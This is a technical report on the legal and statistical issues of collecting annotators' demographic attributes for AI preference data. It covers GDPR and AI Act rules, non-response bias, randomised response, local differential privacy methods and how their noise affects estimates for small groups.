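Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The prohibition covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, which mattered most in HUMAINE, isn't on the list, and neither are gender and education, so collecting them involves fewer legal restrictions than collecting the special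 categories.

Because the prohibition uses the word "revealing," it could cover a long record of an annotator's choices about abortion or immigration, even if the collector never asks about politics.

The exceptions in Article 9 include explicit consent and substantial public interest, if a law defines that interest and provides safeguards. Another exception covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law, which may help a university more than a company.

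The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now makes use of the public-interest exception. Its new Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It lets organisations process special categories of data "exceptionally", where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier rule applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, which would include an ordinary chatbot. An organisation must meet all of these conditions:

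- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access strictly.
- (d) The organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
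- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias in these systems.

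Gathering preferences to train a chatbot probably does not meet this test. Checking whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice to a religious minority probably does, because bad advice could damage people's health, but finding out that the same minority likes a warmer tone almost certainly does not. A group-specific reward model falls in between. The article covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so a developer who has found a harmful bias could argue that retraining requires group-labelled comparisons. That argument is much weaker for a developer who asks every annotator's religion in the hope of finding useful differences later.

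The article doesn't define bias, and the regulation's examples are tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, which have little to do with chatbot preferences. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, mentioned joint guidelines that the EDPB was preparing with the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. They also wanted to limit this processing to narrowly defined cases where bias poses a demonstrably serious risk of harm, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final article doesn't explicitly require the harm to be serious.

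Explicit consent is a better fit for most preference data.

| | Explicit consent | Article 4a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Any specific lawful purpose the annotator has agreed to | Detecting and correcting harmful bias |
| Sharing with others | Possible, if the consent covers it | Prohibited |
| Ends when | The purpose ends or the annotator withdraws | The bias is gone or the retention period is over |
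| Main weakness | Consent may not be free | Narrow purpose, strict necessity |

A developer relying on Article 4a couldn't publish annotators' ethnicities and religions as PRISM did with its participants' consent. Condition (d) may even complicate privacy-protecting arrangements that send encrypted pieces of the data to a second organisation.

Consent has to be freely given, which is harder when one side needs the other's money. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments that a job applicant may be unable to consent freely to an employer's request. Annotators who depend on a platform for income are in a milder version of the same position. In HUMAINE, people who qualified for several demographic groups could do the task once for each group and get full pay each time. Paying people for extra work is fair,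 but it also gave them a financial reason to disclose more attributes or to claim ones they didn't have.

### What annotators are willing to say

Many annotators answer intrusive questions untruthfully. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept about 150 usable responses. Of these workers, 79.6% said they would lie if a question felt like a violation of their privacy, and 17.1% said they would if they feared the answer might be used against them. Age was the most common subject of untruthful answers (52.0%), followed by gender (41.5%) and education (32.2%). Some workers (19.1%) also said that questions about mental health could make them abandon a task.

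These figures count people who say that a type of question leads them to answer untruthfully. They don't measure how often those people do it, so they don't show that half of all recorded ages are false. The sample is also small and came from whoever saw the task first. The figures are still alarming, because age had seemed the easy choice, as it was informative in HUMAINE and falls outside Article 9, yet it was the attribute these workers most often said they misreport.

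False answers from the majority particularly distort estimates for a small group. If 2% of the other 19,000 annotators in the invented study wrongly claimed membership, they would add 380 people to the group's 1,000. The group's recorded preference for A would fall from 70% to 61.7%. If 5% did so, it would fall to 55.4%. The majority's figure would hardly change if a similar fraction of the small group wrongly claimed to belong to the majority.

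Workers sometimes give wrong answers for reasons other than protecting their privacy. Some complained that the available options did not fit them, most often on gender and age (38.2% each) and sexual orientation (37.5%). Huang and colleagues recommend asking for less information, explaining why each question matters, promising confidentiality and letting people decline.

Stronger technical protection may also help. In a survey of 833 European job seekers, He and colleagues described a system that would check hiring software for discrimination using secure computation, with applicants' data split between two organisations. Participants rated how acceptable they found versions of this system. The researchers analysed 795 responses and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

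| Feature | Acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between organisations | 86 |
| Research centre stores the data | 77 |
| Non-profit organisation stores the data | 73 |
| Commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| No payment | 40 |
| $1 gift card | 59 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |

Participants put privacy protection first and payment last when they ranked the features directly, but when they chose between complete designs, payment influenced them most and privacy protection came fourth. A collector who asks annotators what they care about may therefore get a misleading answer.

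Participants were sometimes more accepting of requests for more information. A request for demographics, qualifications and hiring decisions scored 75, compared with 67 for demographics alone, perhaps because participants thought the fuller data would be more useful. Non-white participants were more accepting than white participants of basic anonymisation and encryption (80 against 74) and of storage by a commercial company (61 against 54), so a developer shouldn't assume that minorities will always be the most reluctant.

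These results all concern hypothetical choices about hiring, made by people on Prolific who had already agreed to a survey that asked for their ethnicity. People who avoid such surveys are missing from the results. In practice, people can be far less willing to disclose, as LinkedIn's low rate of self-identification suggests.

### When refusal depends on preference

Refusals do the most harm when the people who refuse have different preferences from those who answer. Survey researchers call the resulting error non-response bias, and it enters an estimate before anyone adds privacy noise.

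Suppose that preferring A is a sensitive opinion within the small group. Half of the members who choose A are willing to state their membership, compared with 90% of those who choose B. If p is the true share choosing A, and a and b are the disclosure rates of the people who choose A and B, then

recorded share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27) = 56.5%.

The dataset now shows 620 members with a 56.5% preference for A, although the true figure is 70%. The standard error is only 2 points, so the estimate looks precise, but it is more than 13 points too low. Recruiting ten times as many annotators would shrink the standard error to about 0.6 points but would not reduce the bias.

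Refusal causes this error only when it is related to members' choices. If the disclosure rate had been 62% for each choice, the dataset would still contain 620 people but would show about 70%. The group would look smaller than it is, but a developer could correct that by weighting the results to match a census, as HUMAINE did. The same weighting would give the biased 56.5% more influence without correcting it.

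People who skip a demographic question may still compare the two answers, so collectors can often check whether their preferences differ from those of people who disclosed. Suppose 5% of the majority also refuse, whatever their preference. Of the 1,330 people who refused, 380 would be from the small group. About 55% of those who refused would have chosen A, against 41% of those who disclosed. The collector would know that the two sets of people had different preferences, but not which group was responsible. Analysts can easily discard this information. HUMAINE's model, for example, makes no adjustment for an attribute that is missing, which amounts to treating that person as average.

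A protection that adds noise can therefore improve an estimate if it makes reluctant people willing to answer honestly. In this example, a method that removed the bias would be worth using even if it raised the standard error from 2 points to 6. The survey of job seekers offers only indirect evidence about whether such methods make people more willing to answer honestly.

### Choosing and wording the questions

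1. For each attribute, write down a decision that the answer could change, such as retraining the model if it serves older people badly. If there is no such decision, leave the question out.
2. Estimate how many people the smallest group will contain. With 100 people and a true preference of 70%, the standard error is already 4.6 points before any noise. If that is too large to inform the decision, recruit more members or don't ask.
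3. Choose the broadest categories that still identify the group in question, and count how many annotators would have a unique combination of answers. Use age bands instead of birth dates.
4. Decide whether everyone needs to answer. For an audit, a random subsample may be enough.
5. Settle the legal basis before collecting anything. Consent should name the actual purpose, including any public release. Under Article 4a, record why other data won't do, and plan for deletion.
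6. Let people choose more than one ethnicity or describe their gender in their own words. Then code those words into categories and delete the originals, because unusual descriptions can identify people.
7. Put the reason next to the question and offer a way out. For example: "Which age band are you in? We ask so that we can check whether the assistant works equally well for older people. Two researchers will see your answer, and we will delete it in six months. You can choose 'Prefer not to say', and your pay will be the same." Every promise in it has to be true.
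8. Avoid rewarding a particular answer. If only members of one group can take a paid study, some other people will claim to belong to it.
9. Run a pilot, and compare the preferences of people who disclose with those of people who decline. If they differ a lot, change the wording or the protection before recruiting everyone else, and publish the refusal rate with the results.

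## Randomising answers before they leave the annotator

Annotators who won't tell a stranger their religion may still be willing to give an answer that the stranger can't be sure is true. Randomised response lets them do this, but the coin-flip version handles only questions with two possible answers, and questions about religion, ethnicity or age band usually need more.

### More than two categories

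Suppose a question has k possible answers. Software on the annotator's own phone or computer does the randomising:

1. It reads the true answer.
2. It keeps that answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the other k − 1 answers, all equally likely.
4. It sends the result to the collector. The true answer never leaves the device.

Each false answer has a probability of 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). The true answer is therefore e^ε times as likely as any given false one, the largest ratio the guarantee allows. At the same ε, adding categories lowers the proportion of true reports.

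| ε | True reports, 2 categories | True reports, 6 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 35% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 4.5 | 98.9% | 94.7% |

With six religions and ε = 1, about two reports in three are false. But a Muslim annotator reports "Muslim" 35% of the time and anyone else does so only 13% of the time, and the collector can use this difference. Call these two rates s and r. If a share p of annotators follow a religion, it will receive a share m = r + (s − r)·p of the reports, so

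p = (m − r) / (s − r).

A religion that 5% of annotators follow would receive 14.1% of the reports, and one with no followers would receive 13.0%, so the estimate depends entirely on a difference of 1.1 points.

Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage proved in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) that Warner's method is the best possible for two answers, at any ε and for any measure of error. With more answers, a method that splits a six-way question into six yes-or-no items and randomises each one separately can do better when ε is small. The k-category method is at least as accurate once ε reaches ln(k/2), or about 1.1 for six categories. A developer who only needs to know about one group can keep the question to two answers by asking whether the annotator belongs to it.

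### Which answer to randomise

A group-labelled comparison contains two sensitive answers, the group and the preference label. The software can randomise either or both.

| Randomised | What the collector can't be sure of | What the collector still sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | The annotator's group | The true preference, which may give the group away |
| Preference label | Which answer the annotator preferred | The true group |
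| Both | The group and the preference | The prompt, the two answers and anything the annotator wrote |

Randomising answers also protects annotators from anyone who later obtains the collector's records, including a thief or a court, but not from anyone who sees an answer before the software randomises it. For instance, if annotators type their answers into a crowdwork platform's own web page, the platform could record the true answers.

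Randomising only the attribute keeps the preference labels exact, so a developer can train a pooled reward model as usual. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, proposed this approach for checking whether automated decisions discriminate. Their examples include American credit card companies, which may not ask applicants about race but must show that their decisions are fair. Its weakness for preference data is that an annotator's choices also carry information about their group. In the invented study, a randomised report of membership at ε = 1 raises the chance that an annotator belongs to the small group from 5% to 12.5%. If that annotator also chose A, the chance rises to 20%.

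Randomising only the label suits questions that are more sensitive than the annotator's demographic group. An annotator may not mind giving their age band but may want to keep their opinion on abortion private. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, randomise labels this way for people who are unwilling, or legally unable, to share their real feedback. A model can still learn from these labels if its training accounts for the false ones.

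Randomising both protects the most, but each part uses up some of the privacy budget.

### Recovering the group's preference

Suppose the software randomises only membership, at ε = 1, and the collector then sorts people by what they reported. On average, the invented study would produce these figures:

| | Reported membership | Reported non-membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5,841 | 14,159 |
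| True members among them | 731 | 269 |
| Chose A | 2,556 | 5,744 |
| Share choosing A | 43.8% | 40.6% |

Only 12.5% of the people who reported membership belong to the group, because the majority is so large that its 5,110 false reports far outnumber the 731 true ones. A real gap of 30 points therefore appears as about 3, which a developer might reasonably decide is too small to matter. If the two groups had been the same size, the same noise would have left a gap of 14 points, so naive grouping hides the preferences of small groups most.

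A weight for each person corrects this. Let q be the keep rate, 73.1% at ε = 1, and let z be 1 for someone who reported membership and 0 for anyone else. Members have an average z of q, and non-members have an average of 1 − q. Subtracting 1 − q from everyone's z brings the non-members' average to 0 and the members' average to 2q − 1. Dividing by 2q − 1 then brings the members' average to 1:

w = (z − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

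The weights therefore add up, on average, to the number of true members. The weights of the people who chose A add up to the number of members who chose A. With y = 1 for a choice of A and 0 for B, the group's preference is the weighted mean of the labels,

Σ w·y / Σ w.

At ε = 1, a person who reported membership gets a weight of 1.582 and everyone else gets −0.582. The weighted number choosing A is 1.582 × 2,556 − 0.582 × 5,744, or about 700. The weighted number of people is 1.582 × 5,841 − 0.582 × 14,159, or about 1,000. The estimate is therefore 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is the true figure. The negative weights use the choices of people who reported non-membership to cancel out the majority's false reports. In a real study, chance would push the estimate above or below 70%, often by a lot.

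For k categories, the same argument gives a weight of (z − r) / (s − r), where z is now 1 if the annotator reports the category in question and 0 otherwise. With six categories at ε = 1, the weight is 3.91 for annotators who report that category and −0.58 for everyone else.

Mozannar and colleagues use the matrix version of this correction, and they also found a case that needs no correction. If a model treats the *reported* groups exactly alike and doesn't use the reported attribute itself, it also treats the true groups exactly alike. This is of little use in a real audit, because a limited sample will nearly always show some difference between the reported groups. Mozannar and colleagues warn that this difference understates the one between the true groups.

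The correction removes only the noise the software added. If 2% of the majority falsely tell the software that they are members, the corrected estimate will be about 61.7%, just as it would be without any randomising. The correction also works only if q is right. Annotators who flip their own coins don't have to trust any software, but some may ignore the coin, and then nobody knows the real keep rate.

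Randomising answers also makes deliberate fraud more effective. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data*, Wu, Cao and colleagues study attacks in which fake users send carefully chosen reports to change the collector's results. Suppose 100 fake accounts join the invented study, and each sends "member" and "A" without randomising either. With no privacy protection, they would raise the group's measured preference from 70% to 72.7%. At ε = 1, each fake report has a weight of 1.58, and the estimate rises to 74.1%. At ε = 0.5, it rises to 76.1%.

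### Randomising the group and the preference together

If the software randomises the group and the preference separately at ε = 1 each, both are correct in only 53% of records. Research on key-value data offers a more efficient method. A key-value pair is a label with a number attached, such as a film and someone's rating of it. In *PrivKV*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed what they believed was the first method for collecting such pairs under local differential privacy. Group-labelled preferences fit this form if the key is the annotator's group and the value is +1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B. The small group's average value would be +0.4, since 70% chose A and 30% chose B.

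Choosing which preference to send is difficult when the software reports a false group. If it moves a majority annotator into the small group but sends their true preference, the small group's average drifts towards the majority's. An extended version of PrivKV instead uses the group's estimated average from an earlier round. This requires participants to be online for several rounds, and the privacy budget must be split between those rounds.

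*PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler solution. When the reported group is false, the software picks the preference by a fair coin flip. These false entries cancel out on average, so after a single round the collector can divide the corrected total by the corrected number of members.

This also saves some of the budget, because a record with a false group contains no information about the annotator's true preference. If the software spends ε₁ on the group and ε₂ on the preference, the total is

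ε = max{ε₂, ε₁ + ln[2 / (1 + e^(−ε₂))]}.

With 1 for each, the total is about 1.38 instead of 2.

One of the two PCKV methods, at its best settings, amounts to ordinary randomised response over every combination of key and value. The invented study has four combinations: member and A, member and B, non-member and A, and non-member and B. At a total ε of 2, the software would keep the true combination 71% of the time, compared with 53% if it randomised the key and value separately at the same total. Randomising the combination is easy to implement, and there seems to be little reason to randomise the key and value separately when each person makes a single comparison.

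It is less certain how well these methods would work for minority groups. Gu and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic data and on ratings of films, clothes and other products. Some of their results cover only the most common keys, because "we usually only care about the estimation results of frequent keys", but a developer studying minority preferences would need results for the rare ones too. Under their approximate formula, halving a group's share of the population roughly quadruples the mean squared error of the group's estimated average.

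### When one person answers many questions

Privacy budgets add up because each randomised answer can multiply an observer's odds by up to e^ε. An annotator who makes 26 comparisons at ε = 1 each has a total ε of up to 26, so the odds could change by a factor of up to about 200 billion.

The total of 26 is a worst case, for an observer comparing two people who would give opposite answers to every question. Members of two demographic groups rarely differ that much. In the invented study, an attacker needed about 16 unprotected answers from a typical member to think them as likely as not to belong to the group, and would need about 76 with every label randomised at ε = 1. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so the noise could protect many annotators' group membership even where the formal guarantee has become meaningless. But this holds only for a gap of 30 points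 or less, and a developer usually can't know the gap before collecting the data.

The annotator's attribute, however, is the same every time. If the software adds fresh noise to it for each of 26 comparisons, the collector can estimate it by taking the most common report. At ε = 1, a single report of a two-valued attribute is right 73% of the time, the most common of five reports 88%, and the most common of 26 reports 99.3%. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives an example for the two-coin method in which someone sends 100 reports and 75 of them are "Yes". The chance that the true answer is "No" is then about 1 in 10^24.

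Their solution, which Google used in its Chrome browser, is to randomise the true value once, store the result and reuse it. The collector then learns no more about the true value from repeated reports than from the first. For an annotator with 26 comparisons, the total privacy loss from reporting the group is ε = 1 instead of 26. The loss from the labels can still reach 26, since each one answers a new question.

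Reusing a value creates a smaller problem, because an observer could use a fixed set of false attributes to recognise the same annotator in two datasets. RAPPOR makes this tracking harder by adding a second layer of noise to the stored value each time the device sends it. An observer who averages away the second layer will find only the stored value, which is already randomised.

The method also assumes that the true answer stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues mention the extreme case of asking people every day for their age in days. The true value changes daily, so the answers together narrow down the birth date. Religion and ethnicity rarely change, but political affiliation might. All collectors also have to receive the same stored value. If three survey firms each randomise an annotator's religion independently and later pool their data, they can average out the noise.

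### Several attributes at once

PRISM published about ten attributes per participant. If the software splits a total budget of ε = 1 evenly between ten attributes, each gets 0.1, and reports of even a two-valued attribute are correct only 52.5% of the time. *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, Gambs and colleagues, 2022) compares two alternatives.

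- *Sampling.* Each device picks one attribute at random, spends the whole budget on it and says which one it picked. The collector gets a usable report of each attribute, but only from a tenth of the annotators. In the invented study, about 100 of the small group's 1,000 members would report on the attribute that defines the group.
- *Sampling with fake data.* The device picks one attribute in the same way but makes up random values for the other nine, so the collector can't tell directly which one is real.

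Sampling is usually much more accurate than splitting, but it prevents developers from analysing combinations of attributes. If one annotator reports only gender and another reports only religion, nobody can work out what Muslim women prefer. A developer who needs a combination could treat it as a single attribute with more categories, but the keep rate falls quickly as categories are added. Six religions and three age bands make 18 categories, and at ε = 1 the software would keep the true one only 14% of the time.

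Sampling is also unsafe if the collector repeats it. Arcolezi and colleagues used census records for 45,222 adults to simulate five surveys of the same people. In each survey, every person reported one new attribute, with budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 10 per report. The attacker built a profile of each person from the noisy reports, then looked for the closest matches in the original records. Random guessing would almost never find the right person, but with k-category randomised response, the closest match was correct up to about 10% of the time, and the right person was among the ten closest up to about 33% of the time.

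The attacker in this test had a great advantage because it held the complete true records of everyone in the surveys. When it had only some of the attributes, its success fell by almost half. Of the four other randomising methods the team tested, two were much safer, with at most about 1% of people identified outright, and two were about as risky as the k-category method. Adding fake data to the k-category method brought its identification rate close to that of random guessing. With the simplest fake data, a classifier could often pick out the real value because real attributes aren't evenly distributed. Drawing the fake values from realistic distributions, such as published census figures, mostly prevented this and also made the estimates more accurate.

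Arcolezi and colleagues recommend that collectors who use sampling keep ε at 1 or below. They also recommend letting a device pick the same attribute again in later surveys and having it resend its old report if it does.

### Apple's noisy votes

Apple runs a system of this kind on ordinary people's devices. Apple described it in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, a post that MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) covered that April. Apple wanted to improve features such as email summaries, which requires examples that resemble real emails, but it didn't want to collect anyone's emails. The system works as follows:

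1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without using any real ones.
2. Apple converts each synthetic email into an embedding that captures features such as topic, language and length. It sends these embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics.
3. Each device compares the embeddings with those of a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic one.
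4. The device sends Apple a noisy vote for that synthetic email.
5. Apple counts the votes. It can use the winners as training or test data, or write variations on them, such as replacing tennis with football, and hold another round.

Apple says the noise works as it does in Genmoji, its feature for making custom emoji. There, a device reports either the true signal or a randomly selected alternative, which is essentially k-category randomised response. The post gives no value for ε, so outsiders can't tell from it how strong the protection is.

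Apple's earlier systems show that privacy depends on both the privacy parameter and how often a device reports. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a privacy parameter for each event and a limit on the number of records a device sends. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the software itself and found a privacy loss of 1 or 2 per item, but a total that could reach 16 per day across four applications.

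Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested what an attacker could learn from repeated reports. They simulated 150,000 people whose devices each sent one noisy emoji report a day, with ε set to 4, the value Apple had used for emoji. The attacker tried to work out which of six skin tones each person used most. The attacker was right 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months, compared with 17% for random guessing. After three months, the attacker made no mistakes about the 5% of people whose skin tone they were most confident of.

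Storing and reusing a noisy value would not easily prevent this attack, because people use many different emoji and the skin tone shows only in the overall pattern. An annotator's comparisons pose the same problem, because each one is a new question but together they can reveal the annotator's group. The attack depends on knowing which reports came from the same person, and Apple says it removes identifiers. Gadotti and colleagues object that people then have to trust Apple to do so, when local noise was meant to make such trust unnecessary. Removing identifiers is also harder with annotators, because whoever pays them usually needs a record of who did which task.

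Apple's voting system would be fairly easy to adapt to preference data. Each device could show its owner two synthetic answers and send a noisy vote for the one they prefer, along with the owner's group, also randomised. But Apple's version records no groups, and its votes measure which text resembles a person's emails, which may differ from the text the person would prefer. Apple also wants to find what is common and deliberately hides what is rare, whereas collecting preferences by group means measuring small groups too. For Genmoji, Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before it can discover it, while PRISM had only 31 Muslim participants.

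## What privacy noise does to estimates for small groups

The weighting correction gives the right answer on average, but a developer usually runs a study only once, and a single estimate can be far from the true 70%. The standard error measures this spread, with about two in three estimates falling within one standard error of the truth and 95% within two. When a group is small, noise on the attribute raises the group's standard error much more than noise on the preference label does, because everyone outside the group adds noise to its result when the attribute is noisy.

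### Why attribute noise costs small groups more

Suppose a group makes up a share π of n people. Its members choose A with probability p1, and everyone else chooses it with probability p0. Without privacy noise, the variance of the group's measured preference (its squared standard error) is p1(1 − p1)/(nπ).

Randomised labels add a fixed amount of variance for each member. The collector corrects a label in the same way as a report of membership, using the keep rate q. The corrected label is right on average, but it has an extra variance of q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)², which simplifies to

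v = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)².

The variance of the group's preference becomes

[p1(1 − p1) + v] / (nπ).

At ε = 1, v is 0.92. For a group that prefers A 70% of the time, the variance rises from 0.21/(nπ) to 1.13/(nπ), which is 5.4 times as much. This ratio doesn't depend on the group's size, so a group of 100 and a group of 10,000 both need 5.4 times as many members to regain the accuracy they had without the noise.

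Randomised attributes work out differently. The collector gives each person a weight w, which averages 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, with a variance of v in both cases. If y is 1 for a choice of A and 0 for B, the error in the estimate is roughly the sum of w(y − p1) over all n people, divided by nπ. The average square of one person's contribution to that sum is

- (1 + v) · p1(1 − p1) for a member
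- v · [p0(1 − p0) + (p0 − p1)²] for anyone else.

Adding these up over everybody gives a variance of

[π(1 + v)p1(1 − p1) + (1 − π)v(p0(1 − p0) + (p0 − p1)²)] / (nπ²).

The second term comes entirely from people outside the group, whose weights cancel only on average. For a small group, it scales as 1/(nπ²), where π is the group's share, so halving that share quadruples the term. In the invented study, it accounts for 93% of the variance.

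The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for groups of different sizes among 20,000 annotators at ε = 1. The preference rates are always 70% inside the group and 40% outside it.

| Group's share | No noise | Labels randomised | Attribute randomised | Sample needed with attribute noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 times |
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 times |
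| 5% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 29 times |
| 1% | 3.2 | 7.5 | 39 | 145 times |

When a group makes up half the population, randomising the attribute adds less error to the group's estimate than randomising the label. Below a share of about 29%, randomising the attribute adds more error, and for a group of 1% the estimate is too noisy to be useful.

The last row is if anything optimistic, because the formula assumes that the collector can reasonably estimate the group's size. At ε = 1, the estimated size of a group of 200 has a standard error of 136 and would fall below zero about one time in fourteen. The problem would be worse in PRISM, where the count of 31 Muslim participants would become 31 give or take 37, so nobody could be confident from the noisy data that there were any Muslim participants.

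More categories make this worse. *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) gives an approximate variance for the estimated share of a rare category when a question has k possible answers:

(e^ε + k − 2) / (n(e^ε − 1)²).

The error in a group's estimated size doesn't depend on the group's share of the population. With six religions at ε = 1, the estimated number of followers is off by about 213 people in 20,000, whether a religion has 200 followers or none. The standard error of the small group's estimated preference rises from 7.9 points to 12.4.

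A different randomiser, the subset mechanism, can recover some of the loss. The device reports several categories at once, and the set is more likely to include the true category than any other. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) reports simulations in which this mechanism detected differences between ten equal groups more reliably than the two older methods tested. The gain is modest. With ten categories at ε = 1, the mechanism reduces the noise variance for a rare category by about a fifth.

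Asking each annotator for more comparisons is cheaper than finding new annotators, but it reduces the error only up to a point. If the device stores one randomised attribute and reuses it, a false report of group membership applies to all of that person's choices. Ten comparisons each, on similar questions, would reduce the small group's standard error from 7.9 points to about 4.5. With this estimator, no number of comparisons would bring it below 4.0, because the (p0 − p1)² part of the formula depends only on the number of people.

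### Planning a sample

For small ε, v is close to 1/ε², which leads to the usual rule for randomised response. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) states this rule as a sample of order 1/(ε²α²) for an accuracy of α. Halving either ε or the error a developer will accept therefore quadruples the required sample. When the noise is added to the attribute, halving the group's share also quadruples it.

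| Protection | Total ε | Standard error with 20,000 annotators | Annotators needed for a standard error of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1.4 | 10,500 |
| Central noise | 1 | 1.5 | 11,500 |
| Labels randomised | 1 | 3.4 | 57,000 |
| Attribute randomised | 1 | 7.9 | 309,000 |
| Both, as one four-way answer | 2 | 5.7 | 161,000 |
| Both, separately | 2 | 15.5 | 1.2 million |

The last two rows use a larger budget because randomising two answers at ε = 1 each uses a total budget of ε = 2, under the addition rule in *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments* (2023). Randomising the two answers separately does so badly because the weights of 19,000 people outside the group now multiply labels that are also noisy. Randomising the combination of group and preference, as Gu and colleagues do, needs less than a seventh as many people at the same total budget. At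 a total of ε = 1, however, even this method has a standard error of about 15 points.

A simulation with plausible preference rates is more useful for planning than a worst-case guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues proved a bound on the error of their corrected estimates that grows as one over the square of the smallest group's share, whereas the standard error above grows roughly as one over the share. In the invented study, their bound is far above 100 points, the largest error any estimate could have, so it gives a developer no information.

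Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, are more optimistic about randomising everything. They wanted to measure how well a model trained by federated learning works for each demographic group, with each person's device randomising both their group and the model's score on their data. They calculate that, at an ε of about 2.6, 10 million participants would be enough to keep the error in the gap between two groups below one point with 99% probability. They consider this realistic because Apple reported half a billion active Siri devices in 2018, and they note that their bound is conservative.

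Juarez and Korolova's argument applies to a company that collects ratings from its own users, but not to paid annotation, where even a project as large as HUMAINE had only 23,404 participants. They also found that error "rapidly grows" for minorities below 1% of participants, so even a very large company would have difficulty getting accurate estimates for the smallest groups.

### What a trusted holder can do

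Central noise barely affects the group of 1,000. The holder counts the members and the members who chose A, then adds a random number to each count before publishing. One person can change each count by at most 1, so for a total of ε = 1 the holder can draw both numbers from a Laplace distribution of scale 2, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. Each has a variance of 8. The noise in the resulting percentage has a standard deviation of

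√(8 × (1 + 0.7²)) / 1,000 = 0.35 points.

Combined with ordinary chance, this raises the standard error from 1.45 points to 1.49.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the holder, who has each annotator's true group and true preference. If those records leak, the noise in the published figures won't protect the annotators.

Central noise also causes large errors in estimates for very small groups. The error it adds is inversely proportional to the number of members, whereas sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Below about 57 members, the noise adds more error than sampling does. For PRISM's 31 Muslim participants, the error from noise would be about 11 points, and the sampling error 8.

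Repeated use is a stronger argument against the central approach, because every central release uses more of the privacy budget. Friedberg and Rogers, who work at LinkedIn, point out that a large company may run hundreds of product experiments a day, while its users' gender and ethnicity hardly change. If the company stores a randomised version of each user's attribute, it can keep analysing that version with no further loss of privacy for the attribute itself.

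In the invented study, suppose a central holder must divide ε = 1 evenly between all the analyses it will ever release. With about 22 analyses, each result for the small group is as inaccurate as if the annotators had randomised their attributes. More refined ways of adding up privacy losses would allow more than 22, and the central guarantee covers the preferences as well as the attributes. But a developer who plans to test every new model on the same annotators' data could well reach the limit.

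### Ignoring the noise

A developer who treats annotators' reported groups as their real ones will get an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. In the invented study, the uncorrected estimate is 43.8%, with an ordinary 95% interval of 42.5% to 45.0%, but the true figure is 70%.

Friedberg and Rogers ran simulations with 10,000 people and ε = 1, in which groups made up 10% or 50% of the population. Ordinary confidence intervals for the gap between the groups missed the true gap, but corrected intervals were valid. The ordinary method also did badly on real income data after they randomised each person's gender.

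A standard test for any difference between two groups still raises false alarms at the usual rate when attributes are randomised, because randomly exchanging members between groups with the same preferences leaves the groups the same. However, the test becomes worse at finding real differences. In the invented study, it would almost always detect the 30-point gap. It would miss a 10-point gap about seven times in ten, but would nearly always find it without the noise. A result of "no significant difference" from randomised attributes is therefore weak evidence that a model serves a minority well.

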